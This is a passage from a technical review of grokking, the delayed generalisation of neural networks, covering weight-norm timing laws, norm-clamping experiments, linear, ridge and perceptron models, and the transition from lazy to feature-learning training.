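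Liu and colleagues also produced delayed generalisation on text and molecules. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted them within 100 steps but began to improve on unseen reviews only around step 1,000. Another network, trained on 200 examples to predict a property of molecules, started with weights three times the usual size, and its test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000. That run used no weight decay, so something else must have moved the weights. In both cases the delay required a small training set and unusually large initial weights. With plenty of data, the training and test curves had similar shapes, and there was no delay. The experiments show how to induce grokking on natural data and suggest why practitioners rarely see it there.

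### The norm-separation law

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the curve of the weight norm bends at each stage of grokking, but they had no way to predict the timing in advance. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed a formula for it:

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post)

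V_mem and V_post are the squared weight norms at memorisation and after generalisation, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. Truong and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds of this form, up to a constant factor, for gradient descent with weight decay. They tested this result mainly on one-layer transformers trained on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97. They trained these models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

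They take γ to be ηλ for ordinary gradient descent. As shown above, pure weight decay shrinks the squared norm at 2ηλ, so their value is a safe bound but only half the actual rate. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, their networks had an average squared norm of 2,648 at memorisation and 266 after generalisation. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.30, and dividing it by 2ηλ = 0.002 gives about 1,150 steps. The measured delay was about 990 steps.

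The same calculation works for the other values of λ at which all their networks generalised. The measured delays below come from multiplying out the norm-adjusted times that Truong and colleagues report.

| λ | V_mem | V_post | Delay calculated with 2ηλ | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
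| 1 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,150 | 990 |

The calculation has no fitted constant and comes within about 20% every time, but part of that is luck. Truong and colleagues fitted the shrinkage directly and found a rate of about 1.41ηλ. They describe this as AdamW speeding up the contraction, though it is slower than the 2ηλ of pure weight decay. At λ = 1, the fitted rate would give a delay of about 1,630 steps, well over the measured one, probably because test accuracy reaches 99% before the norm has finished falling. The calculation overstates both the shrinkage rate, by using 2ηλ, and how far the norm must fall, by using V_post, and the two errors roughly cancel.

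Outside this range of λ, grokking became rare or stopped. At 0.01 and below, no network generalised within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but their law implies a delay of around 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01, so the runs were too short to test this explanation. At λ = 2, only three of ten networks generalised, after about 44,000 steps on average, and at λ = 5 none did. Weight decay that strong stops the network from building up a large norm. This upper limit depends on the network. Manir and Rupa also trained one-layer transformers with AdamW at the same learning rate, and all three of their runs at λ = 5 generalised.

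Truong and colleagues carried out 293 runs, 258 of them on modular addition. The best evidence for the logarithm comes from 49 runs that varied the modulus from 53 to 127 while keeping η and λ constant. The calculated and measured delays were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), but the measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6 from the smallest modulus to the largest, while the calculated delay fell by a factor of only 1.7.

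Another 20 runs used modular multiplication. All of them generalised, but at p = 97 the delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues say the larger norm ratio predicts this longer delay, but the logarithm of the ratio was only about 20% larger than for addition. The difference in delay is also puzzling because the two tasks are essentially the same apart from the few pairs that contain a zero. Manir and Rupa left those pairs out, and their conventional networks took about as long on multiplication (24,800 steps) as on addition (26,800).

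The remaining 15 runs trained networks on sparse parity, a version of the ones-and-zeros task that Pearce and colleagues used. The norm grew during training, and the networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training examples, or slightly before. This agrees with the law, since there was no excess norm to remove.

The derivation doesn't quite apply to the networks in these experiments. It treats the network as nearly linear in its parameters after memorisation. This requires a width far above ln(V_mem/V_post)/(ηλ), which is about 2,000 here, but the transformers had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues respond that the norm followed an exponential curve almost perfectly. But weight decay produces such a curve in any network with small gradients, linear or not, so the fit is weak evidence of linearity. The derivation also assumes ordinary gradient descent, which failed to memorise the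 training examples in all five runs at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Manir and Rupa did get grokking using gradient descent with momentum and λ of 0.002 or less.

Truong and colleagues also used the law to forecast the delay in single runs. They measured the norm at the memorisation time, tracked it for about 100 more steps, and extrapolated where it would settle. Over 60 runs the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts were too long. All 60 runs had the same settings, and their delays varied by about 19% around the mean. Predicting the mean delay from earlier runs every time would have given an average error of only about 15%, so the forecast is useful mainly when there are no earlier runs.

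### Fitted rates and exponents

The same group revised the law two months later. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, used the correct rate for pure weight decay and replaced the final norm with the norm at which test accuracy rises:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V⋆)/(2κηλ)

Here V⋆ is the squared norm at that point, and κ corrects for AdamW. For one-layer transformers κ was about 0.24, so the squared norm shrank at about 0.48ηλ, a third of the rate in the earlier paper. Much of the difference probably comes from the fitting method. The earlier fit included a floor where the norm could level off, while the later one used a pure exponential for the whole curve, which lowers the estimated rate because the curve flattens near the floor. In other architectures κ ranged from 0.175 to 0.37. Nobody has derived κ from AdamW's settings, so researchers have to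 measure it for each architecture.

After calibrating κ and V⋆ at one setting, Truong and colleagues predicted the delays of 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, which covered a 41-fold range. The average error was 17.7%. It rose to 23.3% over 46 runs that included other architectures and moduli, and was 67% at p = 53. This is a much better test than the earlier forecast, but it mostly supports the factor 1/(ηλ). Within an architecture, V⋆ was a fairly constant fraction of V_mem, so the logarithm barely changed. In a separate fit, the logarithm of V_mem divided by the final squared norm explained only 8% of the variation.

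Truong and colleagues also studied the direction of the weights, which the simple derivation leaves out. They measured the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation. In their main setting, networks generalised after their weights had turned by about 47°. In six runs with either the norm frozen at memorisation or weight decay switched off, the weights turned by only 10° to 13° and none of the networks generalised.

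*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) provides an independent check. It fitted a power law to the grokking times of networks with two hidden layers, trained at 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate η and weight decay λ. The exponents for η and λ were well short of −1. The table compares them with the other measurements. The exponents for Manir and Rupa and for the norm-separation runs come from comparing the two ends of the range tested.

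| Experiments | Network | Exponent of λ | Exponent of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Omnigrok* | transformer, AdamW | about −1 | – |
| Manir and Rupa | four-layer network, gradient descent with momentum | −0.94 | – |
| Truong and colleagues, norm-separation law | transformer, AdamW | −1.09 | −1.6 |
| Truong and colleagues, first-passage law | transformer, AdamW | −1.26 ± 0.21 | −1.02 ± 0.08 |
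| Kataria | two hidden layers, AdamW | −0.64 ± 0.05 | −0.50 ± 0.04 |

Some of the disagreement arises because Kataria fitted the whole grokking time, which includes the time to memorise, while the formula applies only to the delay. In the norm-separation runs, stronger weight decay slowed memorisation, and the exponent of λ is −0.78 for the grokking time but −1.09 for the delay. Kataria's fit also leaves out 59 runs that had not generalised by step 150,000. Such failures were most common with weak weight decay, so omitting them makes the dependence on λ look weaker than it is.

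Grokking time may not follow a single power law in the learning rate. In the norm-separation runs, halving η from 0.002 to 0.001 doubled the grokking time, as expected, but reducing η from 0.0005 to 0.0002 made it almost seven times as long. Kataria's learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.03, which barely overlaps with the range in those runs.

Kataria also found that the norm fell between memorisation and generalisation in all 14 examined runs that had a real delay. At generalisation it was typically 0.42 times its value at memorisation, close to the 0.46 implied by V⋆ in the first-passage paper. The speed at which the norm fell predicted the grokking time, but its value at memorisation did not. The formula implies roughly this, since the initial norm enters only through a logarithm.

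Manir and Rupa's study provides the clearest independent support for the inverse law, but also a result that is hard to reconcile with the contraction formula. In their four-layer networks, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to 25,000, and doubling it to 0.002 stopped the networks from memorising. In their transformers the pattern was irregular, with an average delay of 35,000 steps at λ = 0.5, 65,000 at λ = 2 and 24,000 at λ = 5, though there were only three runs at each value.

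The contraction formula poorly predicts the results for two networks that differed only in their activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. They had the same η, λ and initial norm, and generalised at nearly the same norm, so the formula predicts almost equal times. However, one took 54,000 steps and the other 180,000. Manir and Rupa emphasise a larger ratio of 6.9, but that comparison also changes λ. The evidence is limited to one run per network, but it suggests that the gradient can keep the norm high for a long time after memorisation.

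Their study also shows how easily the effect of weight decay can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Four-layer networks failed in all five runs at the λ of the two-layer baseline, but wider four-layer networks with a quarter of the weight decay and a higher learning rate succeeded in all five, so depth alone doesn't explain the failures. Eight-layer networks with shortcut connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, generalised in three runs out of five. Transformers took only 11% longer to generalise than conventional networks at the settings Manir and Rupa first chose, but 1.9 times as long when each type had its best λ.

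### Holding the norm fixed

Observing that the norm falls before generalisation cannot show that one causes the other, so Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a small network without layer normalisation on 40% of the input pairs for addition modulo 59.

Without intervention, the network generalised when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. This value varied by only 1–2% as the training fraction changed from 30% to 65%, but it did depend on weight decay. It was about 49 for λ = 3 and 63 for λ = 0.3. This is hard to reconcile with the original theory, which derives w_c from loss curves that don't include weight decay, so w_c should not depend on λ.

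In the main experiment, the network first memorised the training data. From then on, all its weights were rescaled after every step to keep their norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The table gives the median grokking time over 16 runs for each setting.

| Held norm, as a multiple of 54.6 | Grokking time at η = 0.001 | Grokking time at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
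| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network could generalise at every norm in the table. Between 0.85 and 1.25, the grokking time grew in proportion to e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the multiple in the first column, so adding 0.1 to ρ roughly doubled the time. Above that range, the time grew more slowly. At η = 0.001, none of the networks held at 1.30 had generalised by step 20,000. The group had earlier concluded from shorter runs that a high norm prevents grokking. The frozen runs in the first-passage paper may also have been too short to show generalisation.

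These results change the interpretation of the theory. A high norm slows down whatever process produces generalisation, and weight decay speeds that process up by lowering the norm. But the network can generalise without the norm reaching a particular value, or even falling. The exponential and logarithmic laws don't contradict each other, because the first applies when the norm is held fixed and the second when it falls freely. Truong and colleagues have not derived one law from the other, or explained why the exponent is about 7.6.

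Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because the norm drifted back and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting from smaller weights didn't help either, for the same reason. Holding the norm below its natural value sped up generalisation by about as much as stronger weight decay would. The long delays at high norms had no such equivalent, because none of the weight decay values tested kept the norm that high until the network generalised.

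The exponent was similar for four moduli between 41 and 71. It was about 15 in a one-layer attention model without layer normalisation, so the same increase in norm delayed generalisation much more. The effect was weak with layer normalisation, because rescaling the weights before such a layer hardly changes the output. In that case, holding any single group of weights at a high norm delayed generalisation by a factor of two at most. Only the norm of the final output weights, which come after the last normalisation, was still nearly constant at the moment of generalisation.

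On sparse parity, networks again generalised at a weight norm that depended on weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate. But on this task, holding the norm high delayed generalisation as much as weak weight decay did, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

The norm-separation law, the first-passage law and the clamping experiment all come from one research group in Hanoi. The independent studies support the fall in norm before generalisation and, less consistently, the inverse dependence on λ. The closest independent evidence for the clamping result is the *Omnigrok* transformer that lost most of its delay when its norm was held low. This evidence covers only the low end of the curve, where clamping and stronger weight decay have the same effect.

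### Whether the norm is the cause

The simplest objection is that networks can grok while their weight norm grows. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, Golechha (2024) observed this on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, and concluded that the norm is only correlated with grokking. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, reported the same for modular addition and subtraction. These cases show that grokking does not always require a falling norm. They are compatible with the clamping experiment, in which the norm stayed constant, but a theory based on weight decay cannot predict when these networks grok.

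In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. One penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. Another penalised the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank weight matrices. Both produced grokking on addition modulo 97, and weaker penalties gave longer delays, as with weight decay. With the first penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even as the network generalised.

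They also proved a more general version of the timing law. Under a condition on the starting point, and if the penalty strength β is small enough, gradient descent first fits the training data close to where it started, then takes on the order of 1/(ηβ) further steps to reduce the penalised quantity. If low values of that quantity go with generalisation, this time is the grokking delay. Weight decay is the special case in which the quantity is the squared norm. The theorem independently supports the inverse law, but also shows that the law is not specific to the norm. The norm can also be the wrong quantity. When Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover a list of mostly zero values from a limited number of measurements, weight decay changed the test error abruptly but did not lead to the right answer.

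In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested whether a small initial norm is enough for fast generalisation. They took a network that had generalised, identified a sparse subset of its connections, and retrained only that subset from its original initial weights. This subnetwork generalised much faster than full networks with the same initial norm. They conclude that the delay comes from the search for a good structure. Truong and colleagues accept that the norm is not sufficient, and their results make the finding less surprising, since the initial norm had little lasting effect in their networks. A stricter comparison would hold the subnetwork and the full network at the same norm throughout training.

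*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) instead emphasises the effective learning rate, which depends on the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Raising it helped networks to change their internal features and improved generalisation in several settings, including grokking. A large norm lowers the effective learning rate, but the clamping data suggest that this explains only a small part of why high-norm networks are slow. Raising the norm by about half, from 0.85 to 1.30, made grokking 19 times slower at η = 0.001, while an eightfold increase in the learning rate made it only 1.7 to 3.2 times faster. If only the ratio of update size to weight size mattered, the learning rate should have had the larger effect.

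## Linear models in which the delay can be solved exactly

A linear model multiplies each feature of its input by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. The features are fixed in advance, so training cannot change how the model represents its input. Such models can still generalise long after they have fitted their training data, and they are simple enough for theorists to calculate the delay exactly. They also explain why test accuracy should rise when weight decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, which the weight-norm theory doesn't explain.

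### Weights that the training data leave free

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) starts from a model with output f(x) = φ(x)·θ, where φ(x) is the list of features of the input x and θ is the list of weights. Changing the weights by v changes the output by φ(x)·v. We call v a fitted direction if it changes the output for a training example, a hidden direction if it changes no training output but does change the output for some unseen inputs, and an idle direction if it changes no output at all. Kim calls the set of hidden directions the "grokking subspace".

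A model with more weights than training examples always has hidden or idle directions. Moving the weights along these directions does not change the training outputs, so the gradient of the training loss along them is exactly zero throughout training. Without weight decay, the hidden part of the weights would keep its random starting value, and the model would still give partly random answers to unseen inputs after training. Weight decay slowly removes this random part, while the gradient keeps the fitted part in place.

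A model with three weights, one of each kind, is enough to show the delay. Its inputs are of two types, A and B. It outputs θ₁ for type A and θ₂ for type B, while θ₃ multiplies a feature that is always zero. The correct outputs are 1 for A and 0 for B, but the training set contains only type A. The loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)², θ₂ starts at 1, and the hyperparameters are η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

At each step, θ₁ moves about 10% closer to its final value, so its distance from that value falls a hundredfold in 43 steps. Only weight decay acts on θ₂, which therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ = 0.999 per step. It falls from 1 to 0.01 in

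ln(100)/(ηλ) ≈ 4,600 steps.

The training error is negligible for almost all of this time, while the error on type B halves about every 690 steps. The idle weight θ₃ shrinks as slowly as θ₂, but this affects only the weight norm. The norm is an imperfect measure of progress because it includes both hidden and idle weights.

The example works because weight decay pulls θ₂ towards zero and zero is the right answer. If the right answer for B were 0.5, the error would vanish after about 690 steps and then grow back to 0.5. If it were 2, the error would only grow. Kim's general result covers both possibilities. After the fast changes have died away, the test loss differs from its final value by

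Aρᵏ + Bρ²ᵏ,

where k is the number of steps and ρ is the factor by which the hidden part shrinks per step. B is never negative, but A can have either sign, so the test loss can drop below its final value and then rise. A is zero when the final weights are already the best possible along the hidden directions. Kim proves an approach to the best possible test loss, up to a small error caused by weight decay, only when the true rule has no hidden component.

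### Momentum

Many training methods use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one:

v(k+1) = βv(k) − η∇U(θ(k)), θ(k+1) = θ(k) + v(k+1)

Here U is the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty ½λ|θ|². Along a hidden direction only the penalty contributes, so the hidden component q obeys

q(k+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)q(k) − βq(k−1).

Substituting q(k) = ρᵏ gives ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. The larger root controls the slow decay. Writing it as 1 − δ and dropping the terms that are small when ηλ is small gives δ ≈ ηλ/(1 − β). The time for the hidden error to fall from q₀ to ε is then

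k ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(q₀/ε).

With momentum β, each push from weight decay carries over into later steps, so its total effect is 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times as large. For the example above with β = 0.9, this approximation gives about 460 steps. The exact root, 0.98887, gives about 410, and starting from rest adds about ten more. Momentum also makes the fitted weight oscillate around its final value, so reducing its distance from that value a hundredfold takes about 87 steps instead of 43. The hidden weight therefore takes about five times as long as the fitted one, compared with over a hundred times as long without momentum.

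The law holds only when ηλ is smaller than (1 − √β)². Above that threshold, the hidden weight oscillates too, and more momentum slows its convergence. At β = 0.99, the approximation would give 46 steps for the example, but the oscillations take about 920 steps to shrink a hundredfold.

The result also depends on how the training program applies weight decay. The equations above use coupled weight decay, which passes through the momentum term like the rest of the gradient. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly, so momentum doesn't amplify it and the example still takes 4,600 steps at β = 0.9. In Kim's test with β = 0.95, the hidden component decayed about 21 times faster with coupled weight decay. The same value of λ can therefore produce very different decay rates in two papers.

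### Kim's tests

Kim first checked the theory on a synthetic linear model with 60 weights and eight training examples, which give eight fitted, 12 hidden and 40 idle directions. Across 36 combinations of η, λ and β, the measured decay rates matched the exact root to within 0.01%. Kim also multiplied the hidden part of the weights by various constants after the model had fitted its data. The training outputs stayed the same, but a tenfold increase corresponded to about 1,100 more steps, as predicted. These results confirm the algebra and the code, as Kim acknowledges, but do not test the theory on ordinary networks.

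Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, using 158 of the 289 pairs and initial weights five times the standard size. In the main run, the network fitted the training pairs by about step 400 and reached 90% test accuracy near step 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90%, the time taken was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) raised to the power 1.01, close to the predicted power of 1. All the runs used the same training pairs and initial weights.

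The exponent is good evidence that weight decay sets the timescale, but it doesn't show that hidden directions are the reason. Momentum raises the effective learning rate to η/(1 − β), so the weight-norm theory predicts the same scaling. The rate at which the test loss approaches its final value is a more specific test. The measured rate was 0.00045 per step, against a prediction of 0.0006. Kim describes this as agreement to within 25%, but the prediction assumes that the term Aρᵏ dominates. If A were zero, the predicted rate would be 0.0012, nearly three times the measured one.

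Kim also identified the hidden directions at step 2,000, before the network generalised, and tracked the component of the weights along them. This component decayed several times more slowly than the test loss, so the hidden directions must have changed during training, which cannot happen in a linear model. This is evidence that the network was learning features at the same time, and that a calculation with fixed directions misses part of the process.

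Kim lists several other limitations of the mechanism. It predicts an infinite delay without weight decay, so it cannot account for networks that grok without weight decay. It gives no formula for how the delay depends on the amount of training data, and it leaves out adaptive methods such as Adam and the noise from small batches. It also predicts a smooth fall in test loss and doesn't explain a sudden jump in accuracy.

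### A proof for ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the whole sequence occurs in ridge regression, the statistical name for linear regression with weight decay. In their theorem, the model fits its n training examples early, its test loss stays high long afterwards, and eventually the test loss becomes small. The model has m features, more than n, and random initial weights with variance ν². For Gaussian inputs, the time t₁ at which the training loss falls below ε and the time t₂ at which the test loss does so satisfy

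t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε)/(2ημ) and t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε))/(2.02ηλ).

μ measures how much the training inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, excluding directions with no variation. Since λ appears only in the second bound, weakening the weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. Larger initial weights lengthen both times only logarithmically.

In their standard experiment, Xu and colleagues used n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. For such data μ is typically about 0.47, which gives an upper bound on t₁ of about 1,500 steps and a lower bound on t₂ of about 12,000. When they changed the settings, the measured times changed in line with the bounds.

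However, the threshold for generalisation in that experiment is easy to meet. The right answers have a mean square of only 0.001, so a model that always answered zero would have an error well below the threshold of 0.01. The experiment therefore measures how long the influence of the random initial weights takes to fade. The theorem also covers stricter thresholds, but the number of examples it requires grows as 1/ε². A further experiment, which trained both layers of a two-layer network, showed the same dependence on the settings. Its target was again zero for every input, and weight decay alone would drive the network towards that output.

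### Smooth improvement that looks sudden

Hidden directions are not the only source of delay in a linear model. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a delay without weight decay, in a model with enough examples to determine every weight. A "student" model learns to copy a fixed "teacher" from random Gaussian inputs. If D is the difference between their weights, gradient flow gives

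dD/dt = −2ηΣD,

where the matrix Σ describes how much the training inputs vary in each direction. The training loss is DᵀΣD and the test loss is DᵀD. In a limited sample, the inputs happen to vary very little in some directions. Errors in those directions shrink slowly, and they count for little in the training loss but fully in the test loss.

The size of the effect depends on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples. Late in training, the test loss is 1/(1 − √r)² times the training loss, a factor of about 12 at r = 0.5 and 380 at r = 0.9. Both losses fall at the same rate, so the test loss reaches any very small value later than the training loss by

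ln(1/(1 − √r))/(2η(1 − √r)²) steps.

At η = 0.01 this is about 720 steps for r = 0.5 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as r approaches 1, where there are barely enough examples to determine the weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) reports a related delay in classification, also without weight decay, near the point where a flat boundary can only just separate two classes.

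To get an accuracy from a model that outputs numbers, Levi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a threshold ε. The errors follow a bell curve whose variance is the loss L, so the accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is the error function. The table shows the result for ε = 0.001, the threshold they mainly used.

| Test loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
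| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 68% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% |

If the loss falls tenfold in equal intervals of time, accuracy rises by less than six percentage points in the first interval and by 43 in the third. The model improves at the same rate throughout, even as the loss passes the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in this model comes from how accuracy is defined. Most plots of grokking also use a logarithmic time axis, which compresses the later steps and makes the jump look even steeper. In ridge regression, Xu and colleagues likewise found that the test loss fell without a plateau, but a plateau appeared once they counted answers as right or wrong.

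This argument can't explain every case. In the model of Levi and colleagues without weight decay, the test loss never rises, but in the division experiment of Power and colleagues, it rose for most of the delay. That network was therefore not simply improving in a way that test accuracy failed to show.

Levi and colleagues also studied models with more input dimensions than examples. In these models, weight decay removes the student's random initial weights in the hidden directions but cannot recover the teacher's. Their formula implies that, for weak weight decay, about half of the hidden error remains however long training lasts. Removing the initial weights is enough for generalisation only if the teacher's weights in the hidden directions are small.

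### Predicting how often and how late

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two perceptron models that predict the probability of generalising and the spread of grokking times. A perceptron sorts inputs into two classes with a flat boundary.

In the simpler model, the inputs are single numbers. One class lies above a small gap around zero and the other lies below it. The decision boundary starts too high, and gradient flow moves it down towards the average of the training inputs. Training error falls to zero once the boundary passes the lowest training example of the upper class, but test error falls to zero only when the boundary reaches the upper edge of the gap. The delay is the time the boundary takes to move from that example to the edge.

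Whether the boundary ever reaches the gap depends on the sample. With two training examples per class, no weight decay and a gap of half-width g, the probability that it does is 1 − (1 + 2g)e^(−4g), which is 64% for g = 0.4 and 8% for g = 0.04. One run can therefore generalise late while another with identical settings never does, just because they drew different examples.

Žunkovič and Ilievski call the moment when test error reaches zero a phase transition. Just before it, the error shrinks as a power of the time remaining, and they call this power the critical exponent. The exponent is 1 in their one-dimensional model and (D + 1)/2 in their other model, where each class fills a ball in D dimensions. The transition is sharp in time within a single run, not in system size. The ball model also predicts two separate groups of grokking times. In some runs the test error vanishes while the strongly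 determined weight is still settling, and in the others it does not vanish until the slower weights have changed enough.

They tested the predictions on a cellular automaton called rule 30, in which the next colour of each cell in a row depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Their model computed features with fixed random settings, and training adjusted only the final classifier. They extended the formula for the exponent to allow for data that cluster at the edge of the ball. For three sets of features, the exponents predicted from measured properties of the data were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, while the observed values were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84. The third observed value is about twice the prediction, and in all three cases the clustering was stronger than the derivation allows. Most of the distributions of grokking times had two peaks, as predicted, but stronger weight decay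 often lengthened the delay, contrary to the ball model.

When Žunkovič and Ilievski trained the features as well, the exponent was about 2.5 without weight decay and about 0.9 with it, although in the linear theory the exponent should not depend on weight decay. On average, the features became simpler just before the test error vanished. But some networks formed clear geometric patterns while their test error was high, and others had almost no test error without any visible pattern.

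### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row. The result is still a linear function of the input, but training is no longer linear in the weights. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses such networks to compare the time needed to fit the training labels with the time needed to simplify the overall map.

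Their measure of simplicity uses the singular values of the product matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A simple map has only a few large singular values, so it effectively uses only a few directions. For a given product of L matrices, the smallest possible weight-decay penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With one layer, this is the ordinary squared norm. With three or more, it favours a few large singular values over many small ones, so weight decay favours simple maps, unlike in the models above.

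Tan and colleagues conclude that reducing the training loss to ε takes a time proportional to ln(1/ε), while bringing the map within a distance s of its simplest form takes a time proportional to a power of 1/s. The second time is far longer when ε and s are both small, which would explain the delay. But both rates follow from assumptions about late training. The logarithmic rate assumes that the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers keeps growing steadily, which weight decay eventually prevents. The power law assumes that the slope of the penalised loss shrinks unusually fast near the minimum. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the map would converge exponentially, as in Kim's model.

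Their equations also apply gradient flow to the product matrix, whereas real training adjusts the separate layers. With three or more layers, weight decay in their equations shrinks the smallest singular values fastest. In real training, weight decay alone shrinks every layer by the same proportion, so the product's singular values all shrink at the same relative rate. The preference for simple maps still affects where training ends, but the calculated speed may not apply. The experimental support is qualitative. In networks with nonlinear neurons trained on addition modulo 113, the effective number of directions fell late in training, at about the same time as the test loss.

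### What fixed features cannot supply

In a linear model, accuracy can rise steeply after a long delay even though the features stay the same and the error shrinks smoothly. The same pattern in a network is therefore not evidence that it has suddenly understood something. To show that a network has learned a new representation, researchers have to examine the representation itself.

Linear models cannot explain how a network finds a useful representation, because their features are supplied in advance. Consider a linear model of modular addition with a separate feature for every input pair, like a lookup table. The weights for each unseen pair are hidden, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero on exactly the schedule Kim's formula gives. But with those weights at zero, all p answers get the same score, so the model never does better than guessing on those pairs. To generalise, it would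 need features that connect different pairs with the same sum, so that training on 6 + 8 also changes the answer to 5 + 9. A network that starts with only abstract symbols has to build such features during training.

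## The change from fixed features to learned features

Early in training, a neural network can behave like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this the lazy regime. When the features change, they call it feature learning, or the rich regime. Several groups have proposed that grokking is a late transition from the lazy regime to the rich one. In their account, the network memorises its training examples using its initial features, and generalises only after it has learned better ones.

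### Linearising a network

Close to its starting parameters θ₀, a network's output f is approximately

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀).

The first-order approximation of a network around its initial parameters θ₀ is a linear model. The gradients ∇f(θ₀, x) are its features, and the parameter changes θ − θ₀ are its weights. Training is lazy if the gradients barely change while the network fits its data.

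The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly learning one example affects the answer to another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ, x)·∇f(θ, x′)

Under gradient flow, an error on the training example x′ changes the output for x at a rate proportional to K(x, x′). In a lookup table, K is zero for any two different inputs. Feature learning changes K, while in the lazy regime K stays constant. After training on squared error, a network in the lazy regime makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a standard statistical method that uses a fixed K.

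One way to make a network lazy is to multiply its output by a large constant α. Researchers usually subtract the network's initial output first, so that the scaled output, α[f(θ, x) − f(θ₀, x)], starts at zero. If f is θ², θ starts at 1, and the target is 1, then training has to solve α(θ² − 1) = 1.

| α | Final θ | Change in the slope 2θ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 232% |

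When α is large, a tiny parameter change is enough to fit the data, so the features stay almost the same. Large initial weights, very wide layers and small targets have a similar effect.

### Grokking in polynomial regression

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, studied this transition in a two-layer network simple enough to analyse. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β. The network averages N neurons,

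f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + ½εh²,

and training adjusts only the neurons' weights wᵢ. The output depends on these weights through two averages, w̄ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ and M = (1/N) Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ:

f(x) = α w̄·x + ½αε xᵀMx

The network matches the target everywhere when w̄ = 0 and αεM = ββᵀ. M starts as roughly the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, so learning features here means turning M towards β.

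The initial kernel, x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)², strongly favours linear functions. Its eigenvalues, which set how fast a lazy network learns each kind of function, are 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for almost all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text has ε instead of ε², but its derivation gives the square.) With D = 100 and ε = 1, the network learns linear functions 50 times as fast. It therefore first fits quadratic data with a mostly linear function, which can match a small training set but does not generalise to other inputs.

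Kumar and colleagues split the test error exactly into three parts, due to the linear term, the overall size of M, and M's misalignment with β. In a run without weight decay, the test loss first rose because the linear term grew, then fell after one or two thousand passes through the data, as M aligned with β.

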